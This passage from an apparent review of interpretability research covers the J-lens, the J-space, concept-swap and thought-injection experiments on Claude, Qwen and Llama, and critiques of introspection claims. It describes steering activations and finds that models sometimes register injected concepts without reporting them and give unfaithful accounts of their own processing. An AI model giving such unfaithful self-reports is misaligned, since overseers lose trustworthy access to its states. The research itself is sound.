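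Nanda explains the difference with the basketball example. He describes the tuned lens as a regression, which learns everything that tends to be true at the final layer when "basketball" is active earlier, including conclusions that only later layers compute. The Jacobian measures the effect of making "basketball" very slightly stronger, a change too small to trigger the further processing that a strong "basketball" signal would. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the early layers of Sonnet 4.5, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from its bias, which does not depend on the activation.

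They also compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts where they knew the unspoken intermediate concept. The J-lens recovered it most reliably in every set. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-hop questions and word associations, and larger for tasks such as translation and planning a rhyme. The tuned lens came last, and recovered almost nothing in the two sets where the next token at the chosen position was a full stop or a line break. On multi-hop questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept also changed the model's output about twice as much as removing either other lens's direction for it.

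The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next word through most of the network, which is acceptable for a tool meant to find intermediate content. Nanda notes that most of its measured advantage over the logit lens depends on counting effects on later tokens, since variants limited to the present token did only slightly better than the logit lens in these tests. He adds that the tests may understate the practical difference in earlier layers, because an intermediate that the logit lens misses there can still show up in later layers, where that lens works well.

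### The J-space

A layer has one J-lens vector for every token in the vocabulary, which is more vectors than an activation has dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that a few of these vectors can produce when added together in non-negative amounts:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ, with every a ≥ 0

Each v is a J-lens vector chosen from the whole vocabulary, and k, the number allowed, is usually at most 25.

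With k = 25, every choice of 25 J-lens vectors produces a cone, and the J-space is the union of those cones. Its name wrongly suggests a linear subspace, such as a flat plane running through a larger space. Adding two points of a linear subspace, or multiplying one by a negative number, always gives another point in it, but neither is true of the J-space. For example, in a two-dimensional space with three J-lens vectors and k = 1, the J-space consists of three rays starting at the origin. The sum of points on two different rays generally lies on none of the three, and reversing a point usually takes it off the rays as well. The paper's formal appendix may add to the confusion because it uses the notation for linear spans, which allow negative multiples of the vectors, while the text describes cones.

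The full set of J-lens vectors typically spans the entire residual stream, so the smallest linear subspace containing them would exclude nothing. An experimenter also can't remove the J-space from every activation with one fixed operation, and has to work out which vectors are active in each one.

To arrive at 25, Gurnee and colleagues used a search procedure to rebuild activations from J-lens vectors. They increased the number of vectors until one more improved the match less than a comparable random direction would. In the middle layers, the median activation reached this point at about 25 vectors. Those vectors never explained more than 10% of the variation in activations beyond what the same number of random directions explained. *J-Space* points out that this does not mean the J-space takes up 10% of the model's dimensions or holds 10% of the information.

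Several of the 25 vectors can also reflect a single idea. When the model had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the readout already included "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". For lists of unrelated words, Gurnee and colleagues counted a word as present if it reached the top 25 at any workspace layer. Only about six of the words read so far were present at any given comma, and only one or two were present at a single layer.

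To see what lies outside the J-space, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations. Most of these directions did not line up with a small set of J-lens vectors. Many of those that didn't seemed to do bookkeeping, such as marking the first digit of a page range in a citation. This fits the idea that the J-space holds mainly nameable concepts, although the learned dictionary is an imperfect way of dividing up the activations.

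### Early, workspace and motor layers

Lens readouts change with depth. Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers of each model and numbered them from 0 to 100, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through the model. They divided Sonnet 4.5 into early "sensory" layers, workspace layers from about 38 to 92, and motor layers after that.

| Measurement | Early layers | Workspace layers | Motor layers |
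|---|---|---|---|
| How often the top lens words include the model's next word | Almost never | Slowly rising | Steep jump |
| Excess kurtosis of the word scores | Near zero | High | Falling |
| Persistence of the top word across nearby positions | Near chance | High | Falling towards chance |
| Share of dimensions that the J-lens vectors occupy | Small | Large | Larger still |

Excess kurtosis measures how prone a set of scores is to extreme values, compared with a normal, bell-shaped distribution. A value near zero suggests that no words stand out beyond what noise would produce, and a high value means that a few words score far above the rest. Persistence, or autocorrelation, measures how often the top-ranked word at one token is still ranked first a few tokens later, compared with how often this happens when the researchers shuffle the positions. A topic such as grief or arithmetic should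 persist across tokens, while predictions of the next word should change from one token to the next.

The researchers also compared the J-lens vectors across layers. At each layer they recorded how similar the vectors for different words were to one another, then used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to measure how well these similarities agreed between each pair of layers. In Sonnet 4.5 the layers formed a large early block, a long middle block and a small late block.

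All of these measurements use the J-lens, so the first boundary could be an artifact of the lens failing in early layers. The researchers also tested for a change at that depth without using the lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of the starting vectors for two countries. At each layer, they measured whether the activation was closer to the one produced by the first country alone or by the second. In early layers, the activation shifted smoothly as they changed the proportions of the blend. From around layer 38, it stayed close to one country's activation until the blend passed a threshold, then switched abruptly to the other's.

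This suggests that the model settles on an interpretation at roughly the depth where lens readouts become meaningful. But the sharpening happened mostly between layers 21 and 42, so layer 38 is a convenient marker within a gradual change. The experiment also doesn't show whether early layers hold reportable content that the lens can't read.

The later boundary is how the lens distinguishes a word the model is about to produce from content it is using on the way. In the citrus experiment, "edly" replaced "orange" at this boundary. But the boundary does not separate proximal drivers from everything else, because "spider" appears in the workspace layers and still changes the answer. Content in the motor layers is just tied more directly to the next token.

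Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they placed this boundary partly after the fact, by looking at the measurements, and have no principled definition of the difference between workspace and motor content. Predictions of the next word also sometimes appear in the workspace layers. The layer where a word appears is therefore some evidence of its role, but not conclusive evidence.

### Concepts without a single word

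The J-lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, appears as the separate words "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to connect. In a scenario about blackmail, the lens gave the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues suspect that some of their swaps failed for the same reason, since the model's working representation of a concept may not match any single token's vector.

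They built a "template lens" to address this. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that led up to the word without containing it, and averaged the model's activations at the end of those passages. The template for a word w is

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where μ_w is the average for that word, μ is the overall average and Σ records how the numbers in the activations vary together. The term λI is a small adjustment that keeps the calculation stable. Like the steering directions in the experiments on early answers, a template is a difference of averages, but with a correction for correlated dimensions. On multi-hop questions, the J-lens recovered fewer intermediates as their names grew from one token to four, while the template lens performed about equally well at every length. It decoded "blackmail" as a whole word. But it also sometimes skipped ahead to the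 answer, as the tuned lens does, perhaps because it too learns from correlation and not from the effects of changes.

Even a complete vocabulary would leave out any relations or roles the model may use to organise its concepts. For example, a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show whether the model represents a spider as having eight legs or only has all three concepts active.

Some readouts also make no sense to readers. Gurnee and colleagues call these the exception in workspace layers but have not measured how often they occur. The cause could be noise from the averaging, a concept without a one-token name, or meaningful content that nobody has recognised. Nanda expects such errors to matter more when researchers change activations than when they only read them. Removing an imperfect "spider" direction leaves part of the concept behind, and steering harder to compensate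 also amplifies whatever else the direction contains.

The largest remaining uncertainty is what the early layers do. They may do only low-level processing, or they may contain concepts in a format that a single average map to the final layer doesn't capture. The similarity maps show that these layers differ from the middle ones, which fits either explanation.

### Is reportability built into the method?

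In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, the consciousness researcher Erik Hoel (2026) argues that the J-lens can find only reportable states because it selects states by their effect on future words. He thinks the other workspace properties follow almost automatically, since later layers are likely to use information that can easily reach the output. If a theory identifies consciousness with what a system can report, and researchers also rely on reports to test the theory, the evidence can never contradict the prediction. Hoel calls this strict dependency and sees it as a reason to consider such a theory unfalsifiable. He also notes that the logit lens, an even more direct measure of output, recovers much of the same structure.

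Gurnee and colleagues accept that the method guarantees some connection with verbal report, but their argument depends on findings it doesn't guarantee. For example, the spider-to-ant swap changed the model's answer about the number of legs, even though a direction chosen because it tends to make a model say "spider" doesn't have to be the one the model uses to work out that number. The experiments could also come out negative, as the one on line breaks did.

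The researchers also have some evidence from a method that does not select states because the model can report them. For the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens on Claude Opus 4.5 showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers. Without using the J-lens, the researchers derived directions for the same values by averaging activations from other calculations. Changing 21 with these directions altered the answer at around layer 71, and changing 42 did so at around layer 79, consistent with the lens readouts. Nanda regards this agreement as significant corroboration.

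Hoel's objection is stronger against the idea that a model's workspace consists of words, because a lens with one direction per token could hardly find anything else. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether verbal representations are really privileged in language models or their own account is incomplete. Hoel accepts that reportability may be useful for multi-step reasoning, which is close to the claim that matters for distinguishing a model's intermediate content from its output.

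### Layer bands in open models

Hoel gives the three-block pattern special weight because it isn't entirely built into the method. Researchers compute the Jacobian separately for each layer, so nothing forces neighbouring layers to share a map of relations between words. He then cites an analysis of open models, apparently done with Anthropic's code, by someone at the AI company Prime Intellect. Those models showed no sharp division into three blocks, and some had too many blocks. Hoel calls these results early and says the analysis is not an exact replication. He also notes that the Anthropic paper shows the sharp pattern only for Sonnet 4.5. According to the paper, the transitions are more gradual in some models, sometimes with smaller blocks inside the larger ones, and sampling only some of the layers makes the transitions look sharper than they are.

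Nanda's replication falls between these positions. With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, he built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 64 layers. They used 25 prompts of 128 tokens, mostly from the Pile, a public text collection, and measured effects on the second-to-last layer. They skipped the first four tokens of each prompt because the activations there were unusually large. The similarity maps again formed blocks, but less clean ones. Nanda judged that the workspace layers consisted of two or three overlapping bands, for a total of four or five in the whole model. Some of the paper's other experiments also replicated, though several did so only weakly.

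The work took fairly little computation. Building the lens takes one backward pass, a calculation that traces how an output depends on earlier activations, for each of the d dimensions on each prompt, so using 25 prompts instead of 1,000 cuts the computation by a factor of 40. A coding agent given the paper implemented most of the method well, though Nanda recommends checking such work carefully. On the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a lens based on four prompts took about an hour to build on eight H200 processors and seemed to work reasonably well in limited checks.

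These results are evidence against three clean bands being a general feature of language models. Nanda did find a change of format between early and late layers in Qwen, so the results don't show that open models lack one. Differences between the models, the smaller number of prompts and the choice of layers could all affect how sharp the blocks look.

Researchers can also separate imminent output from intermediate content without relying on a boundary between layers. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest J-lens directions to test their role in reasoning, they left in place those for the ten tokens that the unaltered model ranked most likely to come next. They similarly classed a direction from the sparse autoencoder as motor if the actual next token was often among its top ten lens words. Researchers can apply such rules to a model with blurred bands, but the rules can misclassify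 a word that has both roles. For example, if someone asks a model to name the animal that spins webs and then say how many legs it has, "spider" is first the next word and then a step towards "8".

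## Reportable content and content that acts without being reported

The J-lens direction for "spider" captures only part of a model's representation of a spider. The rest may hold facts, associations or grammatical details that have little to do with saying the word. Gurnee and colleagues split each concept's representation into these two parts and tested them separately to find out which one a model uses when it reports the concept.

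They built a vector for each concept without using the J-lens. They gave the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept, recorded the residual stream just before the reply, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. Then they split the result into two parts:

u = s + r

Here u is the concept's vector, s is the part of u inside the J-space (the closest non-negative combination of 16 J-lens vectors), and r is the remainder. Across concepts and workspace layers, s accounted for a median of 6 to 7% of the variance in u, and r accounted for the rest. Variance is proportional to squared length, so if s and r are roughly perpendicular, s is about a quarter as long as u, and r is almost as long as u.

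Injecting both parts at their natural sizes would therefore compare a weak intervention with a strong one. Gurnee and colleagues rescaled them to the same magnitude, so any difference in effect must come from direction. This measures each direction's effect at a given strength, but not how much each part contributes to an ordinary activation, where r is nearly four times as long as the inside part.

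### Changing the sport a model has thought of

In the simplest test, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it in one word. At the colon just before the answer, "Soccer" stood out in the J-lens readout, and the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the J-lens direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" at every token position, the model answered "Rugby".

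They repeated the swap across fourteen categories, including languages, countries and animals. The replacement was always an item outside the model's ten most likely answers. They counted a swap as successful if it moved that item into the top five, so a success doesn't always mean the model would have said the new word.

| What the researchers swapped | Replacement reached the top five |
|---|---|
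| J-lens vectors for the two words | 88% |
| Inside parts of the two concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainders of the two concept vectors | 5% |
| Remainders, with J-lens coordinates held fixed | 0% |

The inside part's advantage follows partly from the method, as Hoel's objection would suggest, because removing J-lens directions from a vector should make it less able to produce the word. The remainder had almost no effect, which was harder to predict because it carries about 93% of the variance that distinguishes one concept from the others.

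Later layers might detect the concept from the remainder and write it back into the J-space, and the report would then come from there. To block this indirect route, Gurnee and colleagues clamped the relevant J-lens coordinates, holding them at their values from an unaltered run. The remainder's small effect then disappeared, as the last row of the table shows.

That result fits their view that verbal report depends on the J-space, but it may be weaker evidence than it looks. They describe the clamp as covering every position and layer. In the last few layers, a word's J-lens direction is close to the direction that makes the model output the word. If the clamp extended that far, it would largely keep the replacement out of the answer, whichever route the concept had taken through the model.

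### Injected thoughts

A model that has just thought of a sport is already about to name it, so Gurnee and colleagues also tested concepts that the model was not already about to say. They adapted an experiment that Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced in 2025. The researcher tells the model that someone may have implanted a thought in its activations, then asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about.

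They began without injecting anything. They wrote the start of the model's reply themselves, and in it the model already claimed to have detected a thought. The model's most likely next word was "elephant", which had also appeared near the top of the J-lens readout earlier, while the model was reading the question. So they suspected that the model was taking its answer from the J-space at those earlier positions.

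To check, they injected a single J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", while the model read the user's message. The model reported the injected concept in most trials. The vector influenced the output mainly when the answer called for the name of the thought, and the model did not say "lightning" before then.

The split vectors gave much the same result here as with sports. At its most effective strength, the inside part produced reports nearly as often as pure J-lens vectors did. The remainder produced few reports, even at strengths several times larger. With the clamp, it produced almost none.

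In this experiment the concept enters during the question and the report comes later, so something has to carry it forward. Attention does this through components called heads, each of which copies particular information from one position to others. Gurnee and colleagues looked for heads that specialise in relaying J-space content. They multiplied each J-lens vector v by a head's weight matrix W, which determines what the head passes on, and scored the head on two properties:

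- gain, or how large Wv is compared with the head's output for random directions;
- label preservation, or whether Wv resembles v more than it resembles the other J-lens vectors.

They selected the 1% of heads in the workspace layers that did best on both, and set their outputs to zero. The rate at which the model reported an injected concept fell from 0.54 to 0.09. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers did not lower the rate.

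General damage is an unlikely explanation. On ordinary text, disabling the relay heads changed the model's most likely next word at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. The J-lens readout changed more. At the worst-affected layers, it kept 67% of its top 25 words, compared with 86% under the random control. Gurnee and colleagues also chose the relay heads from their weights alone, without looking at the reporting task. But these heads carry whatever is in the J-space, which may include the model's representation of the unusual question. Some reports may have failed because that representation was lost, rather than because "lightning" wasn't relayed.

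### An injected concept that Llama does not name

These experiments show that the remainder contributes little to a report, but they leave open whether it affects anything else. An independent researcher investigated this in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, and posted the results on a forum. The researcher compared what the model said about an injected concept with the output of a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a tool that describes activations in ordinary language.

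The post covers 24 concepts, including elephants, secrecy and loneliness. The researcher built each concept's vector as Gurnee and colleagues did, but split it differently, into the part along the strongest directions of the J-lens matrix and the remainder. The researcher then scaled both parts to the length of the original vector, injected each separately, and asked the model whether it recognised an injected thought.

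With the boundary set at the 2,000 strongest directions, the model named the concept in 80% of cases when given the inside part and never when given the outside part, which held about 70% of the vector's squared length. The NLA named the concept from either part every time.

Injecting the outside part while the model processed neutral text still raised the log-probability of the concept's word by an average of 13.7 to 21.1 nats, depending on the settings. A rise of 13.7 nats multiplies a probability by almost 900,000, although a word that started out extremely unlikely can remain unlikely. In all 32 of these trials, the NLA named the concept and the model did not.

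To test whether the outside part was a weaker stimulus, the researcher joined the outside part of one concept to the inside part of another, for example loneliness to justice. In 12 trials with six such pairs, the model named a concept three times, each time the one from the inside part. The NLA picked up both concepts in every trial.

Several controls suggest that the NLA's descriptions were based on the activations and were not guesses. It reported no concept when given random noise. When its prompt wrongly labelled the vector for France as "ocean", it still described France. It named the concept 46% of the time when the injection into neutral text was weak, and never when there was no injection. In the main experiment, it produced no false positives when the researcher injected nothing or injected random directions. Its descriptions did include invented surrounding details, such as a reference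 to the Batman franchise.

The choice of boundary is a more serious problem. When the researcher set the boundary at 200 directions and tested 16 concepts, the result was reversed, and the model named the outside part about half the time but never named the inside part. The researcher then tried a range of boundaries and settled on 2,000, where the separation was cleanest. Above 2,000, the model named the inside part less often. Because the researcher chose the boundary after seeing the results, some of the clean separation could be due to chance, and the post reports no test of that boundary on new concepts.

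The researcher also treated one figure as a replication of the Anthropic work, but the agreement may be a coincidence. With 200 directions, the inside part held 6.1% of the squared length, close to the 6 to 7% that Gurnee and colleagues found. However, the researcher used the same 200 directions for every concept, while Gurnee and colleagues chose 16 vectors to fit each one, so the two percentages are different measures.

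The large effect on the output scores is also puzzling, because the J-lens is supposed to capture what disposes a model to say a word, yet a vector outside it makes "elephants" much more probable. One possible explanation is that the directions beyond the first 2,000 each promote the word only slightly, but add up to a large effect when injected at high strength.

With those reservations, the Llama experiment is the most direct case of a driver without reportable content. The same injected vector changes the output scores and can be read by another tool, but the model does not report it. The main limitation is that the activations were synthetic. Nobody has shown that an outside part ever occurs on its own when Llama runs normally. The line-break experiment in Claude used natural activations, but the researchers did not intervene on the state that set the breaks.

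### Concepts held in mind while copying

The citrus experiment showed the reverse, since "orange" was active while Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied an unrelated sentence about a painting. Gurnee and colleagues also asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readout showed "arithmetic" and "math" at the earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", and finally "edly". They saw no trace of the arithmetic in the model's output probabilities.

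Neither "orange" nor "seven" appears to have driven the copied text, but to establish this someone would have to remove each concept and confirm that the copying continued unchanged. "Nine" may have contributed to the model's internal computation, if later layers used it to reach "seven". A state can affect later computation without influencing the words being written at that moment.

Gurnee and colleagues ran many such trials in three conditions: the model was told to think about the concept, told to ignore it, or given no instruction about it. They used a generous criterion, counting a trial as positive if the concept ranked first in the readout at any layer and any position during the copying. Almost no trials were positive when the model had no instruction about the concept. A substantial share were positive when it was told to think about the concept, and this share tended to be higher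 for larger models.

Instructions to ignore a concept produced fewer positive trials than instructions to think about it, but more than no instruction. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the "white bear" effect in psychology, in which people told not to think of something think of it more often than people told nothing. Telling the model "don't think about" a concept suppressed it less than telling it to "ignore" the concept. Sometimes when suppression failed, "damn" appeared in the readout alongside the unwanted concept.

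It is hard to say how much of this is deliberate. Gurnee and colleagues found that mentioning a concept could activate it almost as strongly as an instruction to concentrate on it, so the difference from the case with no instruction may largely be due to the mention of citrus fruits. The gap between "think about" and "ignore" is better evidence of control, because both instructions mention the concept. The arithmetic result is also hard to explain by a mention, because the prompt does not contain the answer, though a model might compute a simple sum automatically whenever it reads one.

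Holding a concept might also interfere with a harder task, even if the concept has no effect on a copied sentence. In a further experiment, the model could keep two concepts active at the same position, but it had trouble solving a multi-step arithmetic problem while holding another concept. Dehaene and colleagues see this as a sign of limited capacity, though they note that the loss of performance was moderate.

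In another example, the model was not told to hold anything in mind. The researchers wrote the beginning of a reply in which the model chose an option it normally disfavours. "BUT" appeared in the J-lens readout, yet the model did not go on to argue for the option it preferred. The transcript showed no sign of this apparent objection, and someone who read only the J-lens might have expected the model to change course.

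### Detecting an injection and naming it

When a model correctly names an injected concept, it may have detected something about its own state, or the injection may have just made that word more likely. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tried to separate these explanations in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They told each model that half of the trials would include an injected thought, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. Across 821 concepts, the results depended heavily on the layer where they injected the concept.

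| Result | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to detect an injection (range across layers) | 3.6–53.9% | 4.3–31.7% |
| Named the right concept (range across layers) | 1.3–13.9% | 0.7–12.9% |
| Claimed a detection with no injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

These rates exclude garbled and irrelevant replies. Both models claimed to detect injections much more often than they could name the injected content. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model with access to that content would make related mistakes, such as guessing "rain" for "snow". The models instead tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant words.

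That argument is flawed because the model that graded the replies was told to be very lenient and to count any semantically related guess as correct. Related mistakes therefore could not appear among the wrong guesses, whatever mechanism produced them. The low rates of correct naming are stronger evidence, because they are low even with lenient grading. One default word also dominated Qwen's guesses, which is hard to explain if the model could read the content.

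Further tests separated naming the concept from detecting an injection. In the main experiment, the steering continued while Qwen wrote its answer. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped it at the end of the prompt, Qwen claimed to detect an injection about as often as before, but it mentioned the injected concept much less often if the injection was at layer 50 or later. At layers 20 to 40, stopping the steering made no significant difference.

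The timing of Qwen's guesses supported the same conclusion. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into its reply, while correct ones came after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 for layer 35. Lederman and Mahowald think the model starts with a default such as "apple" and reaches the right word only if continued steering pushes it there. In another test, they made the injected word visible by replacing the model's initial "Ok." with, for example, "Bread." This improved naming more than detection in both models, at every layer.

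They propose that the models do detect that something unusual has happened, but identify the content by other means. They compare this to the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 account of human introspection, in which people notice an anomaly and then make up an explanation for it. In their commentary, the neuroscientists Dehaene and colleagues draw a similar parallel, citing earlier Anthropic work in which a model's description of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it actually added them.

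The evidence for the detection signal is mixed. Steering did not make the models say "yes" to most ordinary questions whose answer was obviously no. But at many layers, they were just as likely to say that another model had received an injection, although they had no evidence about it. At one setting, steered Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of its coherent replies, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that setting, it still claimed to detect real injections more often than it accepted any of these claims.

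Lederman and Mahowald once took the gap in detection rates between questions about the model itself and questions about another model as evidence of direct access to internal states. They lost confidence in this when longer prompts about the model itself lowered detection at the early layers, much as questions about another model had. Prompt length could therefore explain much of the gap. A shorter question about another model raised the rate of false detections, though that rate often stayed below the detection rate for the model's own injections.

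There is also some evidence that models detect injections they don't report. In trials where the models denied noticing anything, Lederman and Mahowald applied the logit lens to the layers after the injection. In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" over "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials without an injection, but they fell back in the late layers. Steering had the opposite effect on plain factual questions, so a general push towards "yes" does not explain the increase. Because the logit lens is only a readout, it cannot establish that the models were ready to report the middle-layer signal until something suppressed it.

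These results bear on the "lightning" experiment, in which Gurnee and colleagues injected the concept only during the user's message, so Claude did not need continued steering to name it. Their relay heads could explain how the concept reached the answer, but those heads might only have made "lightning" the strongest candidate at the point where the reply needed a noun. "Lightning" appeared nowhere else in the reply, which rules out a constant push towards the word but not one that takes effect only where a noun fits. Without the injection, Claude's reply had "elephant" in that place, much as Qwen's had "apple".

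A raised probability may be enough to identify deliberate content, because the concept was available to the answer and determined what the answer named. Introspection also requires the model to register that the concept was active in it. Injecting "lightning" in the same way but asking the model to name any noun might help to separate the two. If "lightning" came up just as often, its appearance in the original task would be no evidence that the model had noticed the injection.

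## Automatic and flexible tasks as a test of how information is used

Asking the model for any noun, instead of for an injected thought, would change only the task, not the concept. Gurnee and colleagues used this approach to find out which tasks depend on a concept that the J-lens can read. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text that carries some information, such as what language it is in, and set several tasks that all require that information. During each task, they swapped the concept for another. If the answer changes to fit the new concept, the task draws on the direction they swapped. If the answer stays the same, the model may be getting the information from elsewhere.

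The prediction came from global workspace theory, an account of the human mind in which many specialised processes work separately and share information through a common "workspace". According to the theory, well-practised tasks can run without the workspace, but reporting something or combining it with other thoughts requires the workspace. If the J-space plays a similar role in a language model, swapping a concept there should change the model's reports and inferences but not its routine processing.

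### One passage, several tasks

For the language experiment, Gurnee and colleagues used eight short prose passages, each in a recognisable language that the passage never names. The four kinds of task were naming the language, answering a question that depends on it, continuing the passage, and saying whether the passage changes language partway through. They swapped the J-lens strengths of the true language and another one across the tokens of the question.

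In one case, the researchers used a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then named the language as French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. It also gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" as the word for "hello", and the franc instead of the peseta as the currency before the euro. The swap hardly affected the other two tasks. The model continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still detected the change of language when the researchers inserted a French sentence.

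The line-width experiment used eleven passages with lines of a fixed width. The model had to continue each passage with line breaks in the right place, state the number of characters in a line, or give the first letter of that number's name. At every token position, the researchers replaced counts in the forties with the corresponding counts in the sixties. In one passage, the stated length changed from 46 to 65, close to the 66 that an exact replacement would give. The first letter changed from "F" to "S". The model never writes the number in the first-letter task, so the swap can't have worked simply by making a number more likely as the next word.

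| Task | Does the concept appear in the lens? | Does swapping it change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Yes | Yes |
| Answer a question that depends on the language | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage | Yes | Hardly ever |
| Detect a change of language | Yes | Hardly ever |
| Break lines at the right column | Almost never | No |
| State the length of a line | Yes | Yes |
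| Give the first letter of the length | Yes, at the most positions | Yes |

The language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in all four language tasks, but swapping it affected only two of them. The readouts alone gave no reason to treat continuing the passage differently from naming its language. So a concept's presence in the lens doesn't show that the model is using it for the task, even when the task clearly needs the same information.

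The line-break task shows the opposite problem, because the model relied on a count that was missing from the lens. The count appeared when the model was asked for it, and Dehaene and colleagues take this to show that the same information can move from automatic processing into an accessible form.

The unchanged answers are weaker evidence than the changed ones. In the language experiment, the researchers describe the swap as covering the question, so the model could still have taken the language directly from the passage. Extending the swap to the passage would not have made the test conclusive for detecting a change of language, because it would turn Spanish into French and the inserted French into Spanish, and the two would still differ. In the line-break task, the swap covered every position, but the number directions were probably hardly active. If the strengths for 46 and 66 are both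 close to zero, exchanging them changes almost nothing. For that task, the count's absence from the lens is more informative than the swap's failure.

### Questions that bring a label into the lens

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether a question affects what enters the J-space while the model reads. They placed one of two questions before the same short text. One asked the model to predict the next word, which requires sensitivity to some property of the text, such as its tense. The other asked the model to name that property. The researchers counted the positions in the text where the property's name ranked among the top lens words.

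When the model had to predict the next word of a text that led up to an adjective, it gave "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens. When the model was asked for the next word's part of speech, it answered correctly, and words related to "adjective" appeared at three positions. Likewise, "past" appeared only when the model had to say when the events took place. Four more pairs, on dialect, register, grammatical number and tone, gave much the same result. For example, the model continued a passage in British spelling with "colour", although the name of the dialect hardly appeared in the lens until the model was asked for it.

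The text was identical under both questions, so the difference in the readouts must come from the question. The model's predictions were consistent with the property in every case, so the model had the information whether or not the label appeared in the lens. The experiment included no concept swaps, so it shows when labels appear but not whether the model uses them.

In a related experiment, they looked for the same kind of information outside the J-space. They told the model to imagine, for instance, that a piece of JavaScript code was Python. Then they compared the lens with a probe that separates real Python from other code, after removing the probe's component along its top 25 J-lens directions. They did the same for verb tense, part of speech and capital letters, using 24 texts per category.

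The instruction typically raised the imagined property in the lens by several standard deviations but moved the probe by no more than about one, whereas text that really had the property moved the probe by three to six. An instruction can therefore put a label in the J-space without much changing how the model represents the text. The model can also represent a property strongly without a label. Real past-tense sentences moved the probe by six standard deviations, while "past" remained far down the lens ranking. The probe does not show which state the model uses to choose its next word.

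### Unspoken steps and the conclusions they change

Gurnee and colleagues ran the same kind of test as the spider-to-ant swap on 50 two-hop questions, in which the model has to find an unstated intermediate concept before it can answer. They replaced each concept with one chosen at random from the same category. The answer that fit the replacement became the model's top answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

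To find out whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation, the researchers built a probe for each intermediate concept without using the J-lens. They averaged the model's activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. As in the experiments on verbal report, they split each probe into a part inside the J-space, here made up of 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part typically explained 10 to 15% of the probe's variance. They then swapped each part separately across 90 two-hop prompts.

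| What the researchers swapped | New answer became the first choice |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two concepts | 60% |
| Parts of the probes inside the J-space | 61% |
| Parts of the probes outside the J-space | 28% |
| Outside parts, with the concept's J-space strengths held fixed | 6% |

The outside part had a larger effect here than in the sports experiment, where it succeeded on only 5% of trials. But most of that effect disappeared when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space by holding the strengths of its associated words fixed. This clamp is easier to interpret than the one in the experiments on report, which could block the word the model was about to say, because the intermediate concept is usually different from the answer. Some of the fixed words might still overlap with the answer, since a probe for China could include words closely related to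 Beijing.

Other examples involve intermediates that are not facts about the world. In one, the researchers gave the model a record of choices between A and B that ended with A. They told it that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad, and to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, then reply with one letter. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one, although both versions mentioned both strategies. When the researchers swapped these concepts between the two versions, the model chose B in the happy version and A in the sad one.

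Nanda finds this example especially convincing because he sees no good reason for the model to represent the strategy at the final full stop except as a step towards choosing a letter. He is also persuaded by an experiment on rhyme. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 planned to end the next line with "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the lens, the ending changed to "morning light". The word before the rhyme had also changed, from "coming" to "morning", so the model was using the planned rhyme to choose the words leading up to it.

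In a third example, the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", and the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from the Chinese character for "big" to the one for "long". Nanda is more cautious about this case because he expects the directions for an English word and its Chinese translation to overlap considerably. Swapping the English words may therefore directly change the Chinese answer.

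The calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, whose results 21, 42 and 49 appeared in the lens in order, gives more detail about what the model does with an intermediate. On Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to sketch which concepts contributed to which others. The sketch suggested that the model combined "multiply" and "2" into a single operation, "doubled". They tested it with these swaps:

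| Swap | Answer it implies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 21 to 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | Implied answer becomes the first choice |
| 42 to 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | Implied answer becomes the first choice |
| "Doubled" to "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | Implied answer becomes the first choice |
| The 4 or the 17 for another number | A different first sum | Almost none |
| The final 7 for another number | A different last sum | Implied answer gains probability, but 49 stays first |

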